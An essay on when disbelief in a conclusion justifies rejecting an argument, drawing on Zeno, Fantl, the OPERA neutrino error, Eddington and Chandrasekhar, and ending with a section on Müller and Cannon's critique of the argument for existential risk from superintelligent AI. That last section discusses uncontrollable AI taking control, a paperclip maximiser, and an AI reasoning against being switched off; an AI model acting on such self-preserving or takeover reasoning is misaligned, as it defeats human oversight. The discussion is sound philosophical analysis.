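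Moore has another defence, which Rinard attributes to a 2005 paper by Kelly. The skeptic relies on a general principle about knowledge that conflicts with a huge number of judgments about particular cases, such as "I know there is a table here". Philosophers often give up a principle because of a single counterexample, so they should certainly give up this one. Rinard answers with the example of a man who thinks a fair coin is due to land tails after several heads in a row. He has made hundreds of such judgments, but when he learns that each toss is independent, he should give them up and keep the principle. This seems right, because his judgments all came from the same confusion, so their number adds little support. The skeptic would still have to show that ordinary claims to knowledge also come from a confusion.

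Rinard's own argument works better for short arguments than for long ones. She holds that an argument succeeds if each of its premises deserves more confidence than the common-sense belief the argument contradicts. If a coherent reader finds each of two premises more probable than the belief, the reader's credence in the belief must be below two thirds. But with enough premises, a reader can be surer of every premise than of the belief and still coherently keep the belief.

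In *Philosophical Proofs Against Common Sense*, Frances defends a similar conclusion with a very long argument. The first claim is that nobody with less than one cent is rich. The next is that if this is true of one cent, it is also true of two cents, and so on, one cent at a time, up to a trillion dollars. The last is that somebody with less than a trillion dollars is rich. Each claim seems to be common sense, but they can't all be true, so at least one piece of common sense is false. But there are about a hundred trillion claims, so a person's beliefs can be coherent even if their uncertainty about each claim averages only one in a hundred trillion. The proof therefore gives nobody a reason to give up any particular claim, or even to become noticeably less confident in one.

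Rinard does not accept skepticism. She argues elsewhere that anyone who accepts the argument for it will end up distrusting complex reasoning on the basis of a complex argument, which is a self-undermining position. But she thinks readers must first assess the skeptic's premises without regard to the conclusion, even if they go on to reject the argument by a Moorean shift.

### Zeno's arrow and Socrates's friend

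Some people can't find the flaw in an argument even after examining it carefully. In the fifth century BC, Zeno of Elea argued that a flying arrow doesn't move. He reasoned that at any instant, the arrow occupies a space exactly its own size, so it is not moving at that instant. Its flight consists entirely of instants, so it never moves.

The usual modern answer is that the arrow covers no distance in an instant but still has a speed. If it flies 30 metres in a second, it covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second and 3 centimetres in a thousandth. However short the interval, distance divided by time is still 30 metres per second. Mathematicians define the speed at an instant as the value this ratio approaches as the interval shrinks. They made that definition rigorous only in the nineteenth century, more than 2,000 years after Zeno.

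Kelly thinks that Zeno's contemporaries were justified in concluding that his arguments were flawed, even though they couldn't find the mistake. They had excellent reasons to believe that things move. They could also explain why they hadn't found it, since the problem was too hard for the philosophy and mathematics of their time.

Kelly doesn't extend this permission to every firm opinion. He imagines two versions of Cebes, one of Socrates's companions in Plato's *Phaedo*. Both are confident that human beings don't have immortal souls, and both hear Socrates argue that they do. The first reasons that since the conclusion is false, the argument must contain a hidden flaw, and he doesn't look for it. The second also suspects a hidden flaw, but he looks for it and finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses. Both keep their belief, and both would have accepted the argument if they had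 started without an opinion.

Kelly thinks that only the Cebes who finds the double meaning has a good reason to reject the argument. It doesn't matter that he looked for a flaw because he disbelieved the conclusion, just as it didn't matter with the flaws in the capital punishment studies. He can show Socrates the double meaning, while the other Cebes can offer only the belief that Socrates is trying to change.

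Zeno's contemporaries could reason from the falsity of his conclusion to a flaw in his argument, but Cebes can't do the same, mainly because their prior beliefs should have been stronger than his. Suppose an argument for a true conclusion would look flawless to a careful reader nine times in ten, and an argument for a false one only once in ten. Finding no flaw then multiplies the odds of the conclusion by 9. Someone who gave "nothing moves" one chance in a million should now give it about nine in a million, and can still safely reject it. If Cebes gave the soul's immortality a probability of 0.2, he should now raise it to about 0.69. He may still suspect a flaw, but he can no longer be confident that there is one.

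In a passage quoted in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher writes that one can "counter" an argument by arguing for the opposite conclusion or "invalidate" it by showing that a premise is false or a step doesn't follow. The Cebes who finds no flaw has only countered Socrates's argument, while the one who finds the double meaning has invalidated it. Invalidating it doesn't alone show that the soul is mortal, because there could be a better argument for its immortality. Drescher thinks a firm rebuttal requires both countering and invalidating. Otherwise two people can go on countering each other forever without either learning where the mistake is.

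### The dogmatism paradox

The Cebes who finds no flaw reasons much like the dogmatist in Kripke's paradox, who decides that any evidence against a true belief must be misleading and so ignores it. People sometimes recommend this. Kelly quotes the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, whose friend begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. The friend said that Peirce was no expert in political economy, so the paper's fallacies might deceive him, and that since he already accepted the truth, reading it could only lead him into error.

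The paradox is hard to dismiss because each step looks reasonable. If someone is justified in believing one thing and sees that it implies another, they seem justified in believing the other too. So someone justified in believing that capital punishment deters murder seems justified in expecting any contrary evidence to be misleading, and it seems foolish to pay attention to misleading evidence.

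Harman's solution was that the belief can lose its justification once the person gets the evidence, so there may be no moment at which the person both has the evidence and is justified in ignoring it. For example, suppose the person's credence in deterrence is 0.95 on Monday. On Tuesday, evidence that is 30 times more probable if deterrence is false lowers it to about 0.39. The person's credence that the evidence is misleading is also about 0.39, because the evidence is misleading only if deterrence is true. Someone who still uses Monday's 0.95 has not taken the evidence into account.

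### Knowing that an argument is misleading

Harman's solution allows that someone's knowledge may survive the new evidence. Fantl (2018), in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that this happens often, and not only with obvious facts such as motion. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" for a person who has spent significant time on it, finds every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. This is the best result an argument can get when it is assessed without regard to its conclusion. Fantl thinks a person can sometimes find an argument apparently flawless and still know that its conclusion is false.

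Trick arguments in mathematics are the easiest examples. Let *a* and *b* both be 1. Then *a*² = *ab*, so *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*². Factoring both sides gives (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). Cancelling *a* − *b* leaves *a* + *b* = *b*, so *a* = 0 and therefore 1 = 0. The mistake is in the cancelling, which divides by zero because *a* − *b* is zero. A child who couldn't find the mistake would still know that 1 is not 0. Fantl believes that people can also know things about controversial subjects, including ethics, politics and religion, without being able to find the flaw in an argument against them.

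Fantl also claims that a lack of expertise can help protect a belief from a counterargument. An amateur who finds a statistical argument for psychic powers flawless has learned little, because a misleading argument could easily have fooled them. An expert should be more surprised to find no flaw. Suppose a correct argument would look flawless to either of them with probability 0.9, and a misleading one would look flawless to the amateur with probability 0.6 but to the expert with probability only 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 for the amateur and 18 for the expert. If both started with a credence of 0.01 in psychic powers, the amateur should end at about 0.015 and the expert at about 0.15. A lack of expertise protects the amateur's belief only if that belief rests on something they are better at judging. Fantl thinks it can sometimes be enough that it simply feels obvious that there are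 no psychic powers, perhaps because the feeling reflects a lifetime of experience.

This part of Fantl's case is persuasive, but he draws a stronger conclusion from it. He argues that people should act on what they know, and that anyone who knows an argument is misleading has a decisive reason not to lower their confidence in response to it. Being open-minded about an argument, in his sense, requires being willing to lower one's confidence if the argument seems flawless, so he concludes that people often shouldn't be open-minded about arguments they know to be misleading. The calculation above doesn't support this, because it still justifies the amateur in making a small change, from 1% to 1.5%. Unless knowledge requires complete certainty, the amateur could make this change and still know that there are no psychic powers.

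### Do amateurs really have an advantage?

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne agrees that people can keep their knowledge when they can't answer an argument, but he thinks Fantl gives the wrong explanation. Someone who reads an article by industry-funded scientists denying that smoking causes cancer may be unable to find a flaw in it. They still know that smoking causes cancer because they are aware of the medical consensus and the industry funding, not because they are an amateur. Ballantyne adds that the feeling that something is obvious is reliable only if enough relevant evidence has trained it, which is rarely true when an amateur judges a specialized subject.

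Fantl replies that some feelings of obviousness don't need special training. People don't have to be moral philosophers to know that certain acts are horribly wrong. He also points out that lay people have very strong support for many beliefs outside their expertise, such as that the Earth goes around the Sun. They do, but as Ballantyne says, much of the support for a belief like that comes from experts.

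Ballantyne also imagines an amateur who thinks that if they were an expert and couldn't fault the argument, they would have to change their mind at least a little, so they shouldn't get to keep their confidence just because they didn't do the work. Fantl answers that the amateur can equally well think that an expert would probably find the mistake. Both thoughts are reasonable. Since the amateur doesn't know what an expert would find, a careful estimate would allow for both possibilities. Asking an expert would often be better than relying on either thought.

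A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews extends this to a case where a novice and an expert both know something and both meet an argument against it that they can't fault. The expert is more surprised at finding no flaw and loses the knowledge, while the novice keeps it and even sees that the expert has lost it. The reviewer thinks this can't be right. Fantl's view doesn't have to lead to that result, because he grants that a novice who learns that an expert couldn't find a flaw has new evidence and may lose the knowledge too.

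The reviewer has another objection that is harder to answer. Fantl agrees that someone who knows George Washington was the first American president would lose that knowledge on hearing many historians deny it. But Fantl's advice to that person seems to be to change the channel before the historians speak. The reviewer calls this "ostrich epistemology", and it is also what Peirce's friend recommended. Harman's solution gives Fantl a partial answer, because learning that many historians are about to deny the fact is already evidence against it. The person may lose the knowledge on hearing the announcement, and with it the excuse for changing the channel. But if the person hears only that a programme about Washington is coming up, they have no reason to doubt the fact or to avoid the programme.

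People who only think they know something may also misuse Fantl's principle. He responds that any conditional advice can be misused this way. "If the gun is empty, it is safe to pull the trigger" is true, although people who wrongly believed a gun was empty have killed others by acting on it. The possibility of misuse therefore doesn't make his principle false, but it is a reason to check the gun first. Checking a disputed belief usually includes looking at the arguments against it, at least until one has good independent reasons to think they are misleading.

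### What is owed to someone who disagrees

A person may be entitled to keep a belief without being entitled to expect others to share it. *One Man's Modus Ponens* mentions an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in which the public evidence that someone committed a crime is very convincing, but the accused clearly remembers not having done it. The accused can reasonably still believe they are innocent. The jury doesn't have that memory, so it can reasonably convict. To change the jury's mind, the accused needs an alibi or a fault in the prosecution's case. Plantinga uses the example to defend Christian faith against secular evidence. The essay warns that this kind of defence can become a license for fanaticism, because people can claim private certainty about almost anything.

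Fantl doubts that we should even talk to people whose arguments we know to be misleading. Admitting that our minds are closed will often put them off, and pretending to be open-minded is manipulative. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, agrees that we needn't be open-minded about a known falsehood but is more hopeful about the conversation. She imagines a friend who has lost his job, spent months at home on social media and started repeating QAnon conspiracy claims. She would ask how he came to believe them and try to make him feel secure enough to reconsider, rather than bombard him with facts. She wouldn't announce that her own mind is closed, but she thinks such silence needn't be deceptive, and compares it to tactfully not telling angry people that their anger is misplaced.

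Fantl accepts that this can work, especially between close friends, but he thinks it is hard to do honestly. The believer in QAnon typically wants a point-by-point discussion and would be less willing to talk to someone who had no intention of learning from it. Hiding that you have no such intention is like selling a house without telling the buyer that it belongs to avowed Nazis, since the buyer might reasonably have walked away. McCormick's approach may well be kinder and more effective than an argument. But it aims to change the friend's mind without giving him a reason to think that his claims are false, and he will still need such a reason at some point.

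Fantl thinks authors should present the opposing case fully, and not just out of politeness. A reader who doesn't understand an argument's methods can dismiss it on the grounds that they would probably find it convincing even if it were wrong. A thorough treatment of both sides teaches the reader how to judge the steps. If they still find no flaw, it is harder to blame that on inexperience.

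## Faster-than-light neutrinos and collapsing stars: two unbelievable results in physics

Zeno's contemporaries never learned what was wrong with his argument about the arrow, but physicists who disbelieved a measurement announced in September 2011 waited only five months to learn what was wrong with it. An experiment called OPERA had timed neutrinos, very light particles that mostly pass straight through rock, and they seemed to be travelling faster than light. Hardly any physicists believed it, but at first nobody could say what had gone wrong. In 1935 the astronomer Arthur Eddington was just as sure that a young colleague's result about dying stars was absurd, and he was mistaken. Well-informed people found both results unbelievable, so what made one disbelief better than the other?

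### Sixty nanoseconds

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, fires protons at a graphite target to make a beam of neutrinos, which travels through about 730 km of rock to detectors under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. Light travels about 18 metres in that time.

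The team gave a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds for known doubts about the equipment. Combined, these come to about 10 nanoseconds. The neutrinos arrived early by six times that amount, a "six sigma" result. If the errors follow a bell curve, luck would produce such an early arrival about once in a billion tries.

The team couldn't time any single neutrino's trip. CERN sent the protons in bursts of 10.5 microseconds, more than 170 times longer than the effect, and any proton in a burst might have made the neutrino detected in Italy. So the team recorded the shape of each burst, plotted the arrival times of about 16,000 neutrinos, and worked out how far to shift one pattern in time to fit the other. Atomic clocks and GPS receivers linked the two sites, and a German institute checked the link independently. Surveyors measured the distance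 to within 20 cm, which light crosses in less than a nanosecond.

Adam and colleagues declined to offer a theoretical interpretation. CERN called for independent measurements in *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011), where its research director, Sergio Bertolucci, spoke of "an apparently unbelievable result". Some members of the team had not wanted to go public yet. According to Physics World, the argument was so heated that the decision went to a vote, and some wanted an independent check of the sliding procedure.

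### A prediction that OPERA's own data contradicted

There was already evidence against such fast neutrinos. In 1987 detectors picked up neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away. At the speed OPERA measured, they would have reached Earth about four years before the light, but they arrived within hours of it. Those neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, though, so perhaps only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light.

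A week after the announcement, Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, gave an objection that applied to the energetic ones. They calculated that a neutrino travelling faster than light would keep creating pairs of particles, each pair an electron and its antiparticle, and would lose about three quarters of its energy each time. The loss is much faster at high energies. On average, a neutrino that sets out with energy *E*₀ arrives with an energy *E* given by

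$$E^{-5} = E_0^{-5} + E_T^{-5}$$

where *E*ₜ is 12.5 GeV (a GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is a unit of energy) for OPERA's speed and distance. A neutrino that started with 17.5 GeV, the average for the beam, would arrive with about 12.1. One that started with 50 would arrive with about 12.5. Hardly any should arrive with more than that, yet about half of the 5,489 neutrinos whose energies the OPERA team had analysed were above 20 GeV. Huo, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Constraints on Neutrino Velocities Revisited*, repeated the calculation in two ways and confirmed it for relatively low energies.

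This is better than refusing to believe the conclusion, because Cohen and Glashow derived a testable consequence that the data already showed was false. Their argument has its own premises, though. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) points out that neutrinos would not lose energy this way if electrons had the same faster-than-light speed limit. A theory could also be consistent with the evidence from space if that limit depended on the density of the surroundings, so that particles could go faster in rock than in a near vacuum. But each extra assumption makes the theory less probable. The objection also didn't help identify which equipment was at fault, so in Drescher's terms it countered OPERA's argument without invalidating it.

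### Why more neutrinos would not have helped

Suppose a physicist thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a new law lets neutrinos travel faster than light, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that an unnoticed fault makes them appear to. Both predict the result OPERA measured, so the fault is still 10,000 times more likely than the new law after the measurement.

The six-sigma significance counts against luck, and collecting more neutrinos would have made luck even less likely. But the main rival to the new law was a fault in the experiment. If the law is false, there is still about a 1% chance that a fault would produce the result, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the law can't exceed 100, however small the statistical error becomes. A ratio of 100 is strong evidence, and the physicist's credence in the law should rise a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000.

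The physicist has to base the one-in-a-hundred figure on experience with complicated experiments, not on disbelief in this particular result, or they will count the same prior twice. For the same reason, the team was right to publish an uncertainty of 10 nanoseconds, its honest estimate of the errors it knew about, instead of enlarging it until the result was consistent with relativity.

A measurement that didn't share the possible fault could help. In October and November 2011, CERN sent bursts only three nanoseconds long, so the team could match each neutrino to its own burst without sliding. Twenty neutrinos arrived as early as before, which ruled out a mistake in the sliding procedure. If the physicist had thought half the risk of a fault lay there, the odds against the new law would drop from 10,000:1 to 5,000:1. But the repeat used the same clocks and cables, and a fault in those would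 produce the same error both times.

A separate experiment with its own timing would be much stronger evidence. If it found the same early arrival, explaining the results without the new law would require a fault in both experiments, which has a probability of one in 10,000 if the faults are independent. The new law would then be 100 times less likely than the faults. A third such experiment would make the two explanations equally likely, and a fourth would make the new law 100 times more likely. Experiments on the same beam share some equipment at CERN, however, so their agreement would be somewhat weaker evidence than this.

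### The connector

In December 2011 the team remeasured the delay in an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre that carries the GPS time signal from the surface to the experiment's master clock underground. The delay was 73 nanoseconds longer than the 40,996 nanoseconds measured in 2006. By mid-February they had traced the difference to a connector that wasn't screwed in properly. The connector let through less light, so the electronics at the end of the fibre took longer to register each pulse. This left the underground clock 73 nanoseconds behind, and every neutrino got a time stamp that was too early.

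They also found a fault that made neutrinos look late instead of early. The master clock ticked too fast by 0.124 parts per million, so its error grew to about 74 nanoseconds in the 0.6 seconds between resets. With both faults corrected, Adam and colleagues put the early arrival at 6.5 nanoseconds, with uncertainties of about 7 (statistical) and 8 (systematic), which is consistent with the speed of light.

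The physicist Matt Strassler at first doubted the loose-cable explanation. In *Finally An OPERA Plot that Makes Some Sense*, Strassler (2012) noted that a loose cable might shift whenever someone did maintenance near it, yet three years of long bursts and two weeks of short ones had given the same answer, so perhaps the main fault was still undiscovered. This was a good objection, but further checks answered it by showing that the fibre delay had stayed constant to within a few nanoseconds since August 2008.

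In March 2012 a neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, reported seven neutrinos from the short bursts, timed with its own system. Their speeds were all consistent with the speed of light. If the new law were true, ICARUS could have got this result only through a fault of its own, so the odds against the law rose from 10,000 to one to roughly a million to one. By June, four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, agreed that the neutrinos' speed was consistent with that of light. Bertolucci said in CERN's update that this was "what we all expected deep down".

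By then, OPERA's spokesman and its physics coordinator had resigned, after no-confidence votes won a majority but not the two thirds needed to remove them, according to Scientific American's *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*. Strassler thought events had vindicated the members who wanted to wait. They were right that something was wrong, but some of them had asked for a check of the sliding procedure, and that check would not have found the problem.

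### Hiding the answer

Disbelief led the OPERA team to look for a fault, and there was one. But experimenters who look for faults only when they dislike the answer will bias their results. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the usual routine. The experimenter compares the result with the accepted value, looks for a bug if they disagree, probably finds one, and keeps fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. Every bug may be real, but the search stops when the answer looks right, so any bugs that pushed the result towards the accepted value stay in. People make the same mistake when they examine only the studies of capital punishment whose conclusions they dislike.

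Four measurements of the speed of light in the 1930s may be an example. They agreed well with one another but were all about 17 km per second too low. Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, compared more recent measurements of four quantities, such as the lifetime of the neutron, with the averages published before each measurement. The measurements were closer to the earlier averages than to the modern values. Klein and Roodman admit that this doesn't prove bias, because laboratories that use the same technique may share its errors.

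Experimenters can also create a signal by accident when they choose which data to keep. Klein and Roodman imagine 2,500 events with no real signal, and ten successive rules that should each keep 90% of them. If the experimenter picks rules that each happen to keep 1% more than that in the region of interest, the excess builds up to about three sigma.

The remedy is blind analysis, in which experimenters hide the result from themselves until they have settled the method. An early example is Frank Dunnington's measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, published in the early 1930s. Dunnington needed the angle between the electron source and the detector to calculate the ratio. He asked his machinist to make it close to 340 degrees but not exactly that, and measured it only after he had finished everything else. In a later experiment, KTeV, a computer added a secret random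 number to the result and perhaps flipped its sign. The physicists could see that a correction had changed the answer, but not whether it had brought the answer closer to what they expected.

Blind analysis hides the conclusion from the people assessing the evidence, so they don't have to rely on willpower to ignore it. Telling people to be unbiased doesn't work very well. In 2015, MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended the method to other sciences. MacCoun responds in an interview with Stanford News (2015) to the objection that blinded researchers might miss a danger to patients in a medical trial. He says a separate team can monitor the real results while the analysts stay blinded.

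Just suggesting a blind analysis can have an effect. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) recounts how the physicist Luis Alvarez recommended one to a group that claimed to have discovered free quarks. The group had been correcting its raw data and deciding which runs to accept, and after he recommended it, they published nothing more on free quarks.

Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, goes further and writes that agreement with earlier results or accepted theory "contains no real information about the internal correctness of the measurement". This is too strong, because OPERA's disagreement with a century of physics was the best available sign that its timing was off. But Roodman is right to be wary of how experimenters use agreement. If they adjust a measurement until it matches the accepted value, it is no longer independent evidence, and a reader who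 combines the two will count the old value twice.

### How far OPERA was blind

The OPERA team analysed their data blind. They used calibrations from 2006 that they knew were out of date, so the arrival time they calculated was meaningless until they substituted the current ones. This kept them from choosing events or methods according to whether the neutrinos came out faster than light.

Blind analysis could not protect the physicists from the faulty connector. They treated the fibre's delay of 40,996 nanoseconds as known, and hiding the final result does not reveal an error in one of the numbers used to calculate it. Klein and Roodman write that blind analyses solve "one and only one problem", the influence of the experimenter, so they do not remove faults in the instruments.

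The team went back to the fibre after seeing the result, and would probably not have spent the winter on it if the neutrinos had arrived on time. If the fast clock had exactly cancelled the effect of the loose connector, the blind analysis would have shown neutrinos travelling at the speed of light, and the team would probably have published that with both faults still in place. A better policy is to check the equipment equally hard whatever the result, preferably before anyone knows it. But no team can check everything, and an unbelievable result is a reason to keep checking.

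Blind analysis allows for this. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* describes an unwritten rule that experimenters change nothing after seeing the result, unless people would think them stupid not to. For instance, they should investigate if every sign of dark matter turned up at midnight on the first Saturday of the month. Klein and Roodman don't think blinding obliges anyone to publish an answer they know is mistaken, but they want authors to disclose what they changed after unblinding. OPERA's correction is easy to defend because the team measured the delay with the connector loose and again with it tight, and neither measurement depended on the neutrinos' speed.

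### A star that can't hold itself up

Eddington's case began with the faint companion of the bright star Sirius. *Stellar structure and compact objects before 1940* (Bonolis, 2017) describes how this star puzzled astronomers. It had nearly the mass of the Sun but gave off only about 1/400 as much light, although its white colour showed that it was hot. It therefore had to be tiny and very dense. Eddington, the most influential astrophysicist of the time, drew attention to such stars in 1924. They are now called white dwarfs, and they are what is left when a star like the Sun runs out of fuel.

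In 1930 Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, then 19, worked on the theory of these stars during the voyage from India to England. His argument can be put like this:

- A white dwarf has no fuel left, so only the pressure of its electrons holds it up against gravity. (Quantum theory forbids two electrons to share the same state, so squeezing them together forces them to move faster.)
- Electrons can't go faster than light, so their pressure rises more slowly once they are close to that speed.
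- The heavier the star, the more pressure it needs.
- Therefore, above a certain mass, a white dwarf can't hold itself up.

The conclusion follows from how each pressure depends on the star's mass *M* and radius *R*:

$$P_{\text{needed}} \propto \frac{M^2}{R^4} \qquad P_{\text{slow electrons}} \propto \frac{M^{5/3}}{R^5} \qquad P_{\text{fast electrons}} \propto \frac{M^{4/3}}{R^4}$$

If the star shrinks to half its radius, it needs 16 times the pressure. Slow electrons supply 32 times as much, so a star with too little pressure can shrink until it has enough. Electrons near the speed of light supply only 16 times as much, so shrinking no longer helps. If the star's mass doubles, it needs 4 times the pressure, but fast electrons supply only about 2.5 times as much.

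The limit Chandrasekhar found is now given as 1.44 times the mass of the Sun. He wasn't the first to find one. *Anderson and Stoner Published White Dwarf Mass Limits Before Chandrasekhar* (2011) credits two earlier authors, and says Stoner's limit was about 20% higher because he used a cruder model of how density varies inside the star. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau also reached a limit independently. These other derivations made an error in Chandrasekhar's mathematics unlikely. But they shared his premise about fast electrons, so they couldn't test it, just as OPERA's short bursts couldn't test what they shared with the original measurement.

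### The premise Eddington gave up

Chandrasekhar presented his full theory to the Royal Astronomical Society in London in January 1935. Eddington spoke next. He saw that the theory implied a star above the limit would go on shrinking until its gravity was so strong that light could not escape. We now call such an object a black hole. Eddington thought there should be a law of nature "to prevent a star from behaving in this absurd way".

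This is a Moorean shift. Eddington accepted that the conclusion followed but rejected it, so he had to deny a premise. He denied the one about fast electrons, calling the formula behind it erroneous. If the formula for slow electrons is used instead, every star has a radius at which it can support itself against its own gravity, and Eddington believed that all dying stars reach one.

He did give a reason, complaining in a remark quoted in *On the Critical Mass* that the formula combined relativistic mechanics with a non-relativistic quantum theory. This was a respectable worry that experts could examine. Paul Dirac had published a relativistic quantum theory of the electron in 1928. In 1942 Dirac, Rudolf Peierls and Maurice Pryce published a reply to Eddington's objections, defending the usual way of combining the two theories.

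A different assumption in Chandrasekhar's calculation was questionable. *On the Critical Mass* notes that a star reaches his limit only when the density at its centre is infinite, which is impossible in a real star. Correcting this changes the limit slightly but does not remove it.

Eddington's stature kept astronomers from widely accepting the limit for decades, according to *Asteroseismology across the HR diagram* (2022). The discovery of pulsars in 1967 showed that some stars do collapse far beyond the white dwarf stage, and Chandrasekhar shared the Nobel Prize in 1983. Eddington was nearly right about how stars end, since most do become white dwarfs because they start light enough or lose enough mass to stay below the limit.

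### What the two disbeliefs rested on

Physicists doubted faster-than-light neutrinos because relativity had passed every test for a century, and observations of the 1987 supernova had tested it for neutrinos in particular. Eddington had no comparable evidence that stars can't collapse. Nobody had seen a collapsed star, but nobody in 1935 would have expected to, because telescopes can't easily detect an object that lets no light escape. His doubt came mostly from a sense of how nature ought to behave. He should have been cautious about trusting that sense, since white dwarfs had seemed absurd too, and he had accepted them even though, by his own account, a ton of their material would fit in a matchbox.

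The evidence for the two results also differed. A new long-distance timing system can easily have a fault, but Chandrasekhar's formula came from two theories that had each passed many tests. Suppose a physicist of 1935 thinks there is a one in ten chance that nature allows stars to collapse, and a one in twenty chance that these theories would imply a limit even if it doesn't. Since the theories do imply a limit, the physicist should compare 0.1 for a real limit with 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045, for a false one. Even this skeptic should then think the limit about twice as likely to be real as not. To go on disbelieving it, the physicist would need to have started with a probability below about one in twenty-one, and it is hard to see what evidence could have justified that.

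In both cases, disbelief pointed to something people could check. OPERA's result depended on a distance, some clocks and a method of matching two patterns, and physicists could test each without deciding whether Einstein was right. Eddington's objection was also specific, so he was more like the Cebes who looks for a flaw than the one who doesn't bother. But unlike either Cebes, he claimed to have found a flaw, specialists in quantum theory examined it and disagreed, and he neither answered them convincingly nor found another.

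The OPERA team kept investigating after its first repeat failed to remove the anomaly, and the neighbouring experiments were ready to report an early arrival if they saw one. Eddington, by contrast, defended his position until he died in 1944. *Asteroseismology across the HR diagram* notes that his confrontation with Chandrasekhar also had overtones of age, rank, race and empire. These may have made it easier for others to side with Eddington. Astronomers who did so had no evidence about stars that Chandrasekhar lacked. They were relying on Eddington's opinion, so their agreement added no independent support for it.

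## Müller and Cannon's two-premise argument: checking the structure of the case for AI catastrophe

Nobody can check a prediction of AI catastrophe with a second detector, as ICARUS checked OPERA's neutrinos. But anyone can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, put what they call the standard argument into this form:

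- Premise 1: There is a realistic prospect of superintelligent AI, and humans would not be able to control it.
- Premise 2: Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
- Conclusion: Superintelligent AI is an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

The first premise goes back at least to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good added that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The second premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything into them, including people.

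Müller and Cannon think each premise is true if we read it charitably, but they object that no single reading makes both true.

### One word with two meanings

Müller and Cannon think the argument about AI relies on a change in the meaning of "intelligence" between its premises. The argument "Rivers have banks, and banks lend money, so rivers have something that lends money" has the same flaw. Both of its premises are true if "banks" changes its meaning between them, but then the conclusion doesn't follow. If the word keeps one meaning, one of the premises is false.

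Müller and Cannon say that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. In the first premise it means general intelligence, which is the human kind but more of it. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. In the second premise "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal.

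Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises. People can think about their goals and sometimes change them. Someone raised to count grains of sand might come to see this as a waste of a life. An AI that surpasses people in every domain should be able to do the same, so it is no longer clear that it could keep a goal regardless of what the goal is.

Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises. A chess program can beat every human player and still be harmless, because its calculations cover only the board. To be dangerous, it would have to take into account that it can't win if it is switched off, or that it could win by killing its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They ask why an AI that can widen its view as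 the general does wouldn't also consider whether winning at chess matters.

Müller and Cannon also consider repairing the argument by assuming either that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflecting on goals, or that an AI could see what is right and not care. They think each is a large extra assumption that needs its own defence. They conclude that there is so far no sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI, but add that they could be wrong or could have missed an argument.

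### Does one meaning work after all?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he agrees that a superintelligent paperclip maker could ask itself whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. But to answer, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, changing goals is nearly always a mistake.

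Häggström describes one exception, in which a still more powerful AI threatens to smash the paperclip maker and all its paperclips, but promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker switches to preserving ecosystems. The paperclip maker works out that switching leads to more paperclips, so it switches.

Müller and Cannon list thoughts that a superintelligent Go player would supposedly be unable to reach, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. The thought about promises is also false if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go".

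But "better" might have an objective meaning. Häggström accepts that the argument would fail if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and if knowing them would make it act on them. He doubts that all three hold. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a survey of philosophers in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that such truths exist. Only 41% favoured internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily bring some reason or motivation to act. A reader who treated those percentages as the probabilities of the two views could consistently put the probability that both are true anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.41. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which suggests a figure towards the lower end.

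Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. Under internalism, someone can call killing wrong and feel no reluctance to kill, but that person isn't making a genuine moral judgment. An AI could therefore write excellent ethics papers and then turn everyone into paperclips, and internalists would conclude only that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

Häggström and Dung seem to be right about the main charge. Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an agent can pursue for their own sake, not about whether it can think about those goals. An agent could be very good at finding ways to achieve its goals in every domain, including ethics and psychology, without a motive to change the goals themselves. So "intelligence" can keep one meaning throughout the argument.

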